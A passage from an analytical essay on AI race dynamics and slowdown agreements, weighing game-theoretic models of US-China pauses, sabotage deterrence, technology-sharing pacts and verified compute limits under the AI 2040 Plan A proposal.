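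Critics also object that a pause would attract outsiders, as high prices did for some of the cartels discussed earlier. Suppose Gan's three labs keep to 0.06% while a fourth, with the same computing power as each of them, races at 50%. If every lab's danger depends only on its own speed, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to about 41%, and the outsider has about a 94% chance of winning the prize. The agreement would therefore have to cover any company that came near the frontier, including foreign ones, or let members speed up when an outsider did.

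This objection weakens the first one. If newcomers can easily catch up, a pause won't protect the incumbents' profits for long. If chip costs or a licensing rule prevent that, the pause is more stable and also more useful to the incumbents. A government that wants a stable slowdown will have to accept some of the second danger and police prices and licenses separately.

The companies might also be calling for a slowdown just for publicity. An insincere company can make such a call as easily as a sincere one, so the statements are very weak evidence of sincerity. Even OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" is weak evidence, because it was raising $30 billion privately at the time. A company would give stronger evidence by letting evaluators measure its pace of research and tell its rivals as soon as it sped up, since a company that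 planned to cheat would have good reason to refuse.

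## Judge an agreement between states

A slowdown that binds only American companies can last only until Chinese developers catch up, so a longer one needs an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments have some advantages over five companies because they can license developers, inspect data centers and direct the supply of chips, and antitrust law doesn't prevent them from coordinating.

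Other differences make restraint harder. A company that comes second loses customers, while a state that comes second may have to live under its rival's military dominance. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but no court could make the United States or China keep its word. States can also use force, either to punish a breach or to attack a rival that has kept its promises.

### The gap and the official positions

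The AI Futures Project puts the leader's head start at four to eight months, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses six. DeepSeek R1 fits these estimates, since it came out about four months after the OpenAI model it matched. The gap in computing capacity is probably wider. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, which implies that the follower has less than 2% of the leader's computing power for research if both use their chips equally well. But Gan derived the 13% from an assumed catch-up time, so it can't replace a count of chips.

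If the leader stopped, the follower would need longer than six months to draw level, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. With steady research of its own, it would need

ln(1 + *u*)/δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is how much faster that learning is than its own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13% and *u* is 3.9, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close. The 12 months is another AI Futures Project judgment, and Gan chose the other numbers to fit it.

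Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States would stay ahead of China. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A reader commenting on *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, cited China's latest five-year plan as a sign that Beijing cares more about spreading cheap models through industry.

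The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit, declaring in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration does not commit either government to slow AI development. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military AI. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

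### Whether restraint serves each state's interest

In Root's one-shot game, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, although repetition made restraint possible in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Repetition helps cooperation when a breach brings punishment but doesn't otherwise change the players' positions. It can hurt cooperation when an advantage gained in one round carries over to later rounds, a point Gan takes from Garfinkel and Skaperdas's work on war. The option of a preemptive strike adds instability, since a state that fears an attack has a reason to attack first. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared risks that build up over time, such as misaligned AI.

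Roussel and colleagues leave sabotage out. In their model, a state does better to pause alongside a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

*C* is how bad losing control of superintelligence would be, as a multiple of how good a safe win would be. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 for none to 1 for winner-take-all. *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, and *s* is the chance that a winner who raced keeps control, which the paper sets at 85%. *B* measures how much racing helps against a rival that has paused, and is 1.5 when there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

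Suppose the race is winner-take-all and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both sides do the same. The formula above, and a similar one for a rival that races, give these thresholds for *C*:

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Follower | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| Either of two level states | 1.6 | 8.9 |

When one state is ahead, a joint pause is stable only if the follower thinks losing control is at least 3.1 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 for evenly matched rivals. But above 3.1 the joint pause is also the only equilibrium, because the leader would pause whatever the follower did. Evenly matched rivals could still end up in a race at any ratio below 8.9. With a gap, states must therefore perceive more danger before they will pause, but trust is less of a problem once they do.

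On these numbers, Beijing's view of the danger matters more than Washington's. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising and cite open letters, American opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. Little of this evidence shows what China's leaders think. A smaller prize would also help, because the follower's threshold would fall from 3.1 to 1.9 if *W* were 0.7.

As with level rivals, the formulas overstate a pausing state's chance of winning. They put a paused leader's chance of beating a racing rival at 47%, so the leader's real threshold for pausing alone is probably far above 2.9.

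As noted earlier, Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A likely reason is that a follower that can accept defeat will stop taking risks once it is far behind, while one that can't may gamble on an untested system. If Washington and Beijing are bitter enough rivals, a wider American lead could make the race more dangerous.

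### Whether a slowdown hands the lead to China

People who want the United States to race believe that AGI will soon be feasible, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, and that China is racing or soon will be. If they are right, restraint could leave the United States insecure. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Sarah Kreps goes further in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

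Some supporters of restraint accept part of the objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its proposed treaty would give up the American lead and that inspections could leak sensitive information. It recommends the treaty anyway, on the grounds that a race would be even riskier.

Gan's scenario shows how much depends on the length of the slowdown:

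| Policy | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

A one-year pause by the leader alone does almost as much good as a joint one, and it ends just as the follower catches up. If the pause lasted longer, the follower would overtake the leader. The objection is therefore too strong when applied to a short pause, but correct for a long one that China doesn't join.

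It is also correct for some permanent limits. The common rule that cut American labs' research share to 0.06% would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. The lowest constant share that keeps the leader ahead until the finish is 0.85%, which carries a 72% risk of catastrophe. At 2.5% the risk is 57%, because the leader finishes sooner.

A domestic rule can backfire. In one case, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when a follower with highly capable systems and no ceiling can catch up.

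All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defense. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk. An agreement would then also have to govern what happens after the pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the objection in the usual way, by arguing that racing makes the rival race. The evidence that China isn't yet racing supports this reply, though that could change quickly.

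Another version of this reply doesn't depend on what Beijing intends. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival. Halving the rate of that learning would let the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and lower the risk from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lower the risk only to 24%. If the 81% is roughly right, American labs could gain more time by guarding their methods than Washington could by slowing the growth of China's computing power.

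### What could hold an agreement together

Since nobody else will enforce their agreement, the two states need punishments they can carry out themselves. Each of the main proposals relies on a different punishment.

| Arrangement | When the other side must learn of a breach | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in return for restraint | Before the follower can win the race, or the leader can escape its threat to resume | The follower resumes racing, or the leader stops sharing |
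| Threatened sabotage | Before the rival's AI gives it a decisive advantage | Attacks on training runs or data centers |
| Verified limits on computing power | Before a secret program can catch up, which takes 12 months at first in Gan's example | A return to racing, or the destruction of computing power built under the agreement |

### Technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager model their proposed pact on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy and those countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so. In the AI version, the follower stays out of the race for the most powerful systems, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries, perhaps all its research up to a certain date.

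Paying the follower to stay out wouldn't work, though it would be simpler than sharing knowledge. A follower that received a lump sum could keep the money and go on racing. The leader would stop regular payments once it was too far ahead to need them, and a follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to share.

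The gap between the leader and the follower determines whether such a deal is possible. If near-term advances bring only small benefits, the leader can keep a distant follower out of the race. If both the near-term benefits and the prize for finishing are large, as they seem to be in AI, the follower must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. China is probably close enough. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. A leader would also find it hard to profit from a hidden discovery without revealing it in its products.

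The pact has two weaknesses as a slowdown agreement. It restrains the follower but removes only some of the leader's reasons to hurry, so China would have to accept second place while American companies continued. It also depends on governments being able to separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Critics of the nuclear bargain worry that civilian nuclear assistance spread weapons technology, and AI research is probably harder to divide, because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a military one.

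### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly degrading its training runs and, in the extreme, by attacking its data centers.

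Root's one-shot game shows one way the threat of sabotage could fail to deter a state from racing. A threat deters a state only if the state can avoid the attack by holding back. If a rival benefits from sabotage whatever the state does, the state gets attacked even if it slows down, so the threat gives it no reason to slow down.

The threat may also be empty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Suppose a state would lose 100 units of value if a rival became dominant and 1,000 in a war, and an attack has an even chance of stopping the rival. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 5%. If the attack would only delay the rival, the acceptable risk is lower.

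Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, but they think a state might risk war if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A response that late would leave little time to check the evidence, and AI is harder to count than missiles, so a false alarm could start a war.

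In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could lower the risk of attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This would help only if rivals believed the promise, and an American lead large enough to frighten them would also make the promise easier to break.

### Verified limits on computing power

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, says the two sides could check on each other by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, tracing about 98.5% of existing ones and moving them to data centers that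 both could audit. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, write that if one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy the computing power built since the deal, either because it had a kill switch or because the computers were in third countries within its reach.

Gan tests whether the threat to resume development could alone sustain a verified pause, without that punishment. The payoffs are invented: each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 1 from a race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

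Suppose inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country must respond within *w* months. The chance of catching the program in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A program caught in time leads to a race, worth 1, so cheating doesn't pay if

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/*w* = 0.383/*w*

With 12 months to respond, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average, to make cheating worth no more than keeping the agreement. Inspectors would then have only a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, so a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed. Raising the chance of catching it to 90% would take six times as much monitoring.

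In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would accept an *m* above 0.056. Monitoring at that level deters cheating only if the other country has at least 6.9 months to respond.

Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. That leaves less time to respond, even though the visible gap doesn't shrink.

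| Month of the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, far short of Plan A's five years, the value falls below 1 and both countries would rather race. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the other country needs two months to restart its research, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research raises the limit to 25.5 months.

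A follower catches up sooner when its computing power is closer to the leader's. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two countries could never agree at the baseline monitoring cost. If China's computing power grows faster than America's, the agreement becomes harder to sustain even if Chinese models get no closer to American ones.

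The leader's threat to resume racing also has to be believable. If a race carried the full 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower could cheat without fear of setting off a race. Safety research during the pause would lower the risk enough to make the threat believable after about six months, but the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4.

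These dates may be too pessimistic for Plan A, because Gan assumes the secret program has the follower's normal computing power. Under Plan A, most of that computing power would be in audited data centers, where inspectors could quickly see a change of use. If a country instead hid 1.5% of its chips and added no more, Gan's equations imply that its program would need about 33 months to catch a paused leader, and that this time wouldn't shrink as the pause went on. A decisive advantage would require more than catching up, and Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden program of this size would need more than a decade before it could provide one.

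In Gan's model, if the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after restarting. Such a breach is tempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation.

A better algorithm would threaten Plan A more than a few more hidden chips would, because a discovery that let a small cluster do the work of a large one could make the untraced 1.5% dangerous. Participants in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* note that algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project, which is why the plan lets computing power grow but tries to hold back algorithmic progress.

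The AI Futures Project puts a secret program's chance of success below 10% and concludes that a government wouldn't try one. A reader replied that China could gain from the agreement even if its secret program failed, because slowing America might be its main goal. Alexander makes a similar point in the plan's favor, arguing that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind. The tie that would persuade Beijing to sign therefore also gives Washington a reason to refuse, unless Washington fears the race more than it values its lead.

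Verification can't settle whether an agreement between states will hold. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either state a reason to keep the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also points out that the two sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the rules for settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI 2040 plan has no decision-making procedures, so the two governments could agree on every fact about their data centers and still deadlock over what to allow.

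Past agreements partly support this criticism. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation over tensions about Ukraine. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, about two years after it took effect, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. A five-year pause would span at least one American presidential election, so Beijing would have to judge whether the next president would keep it.
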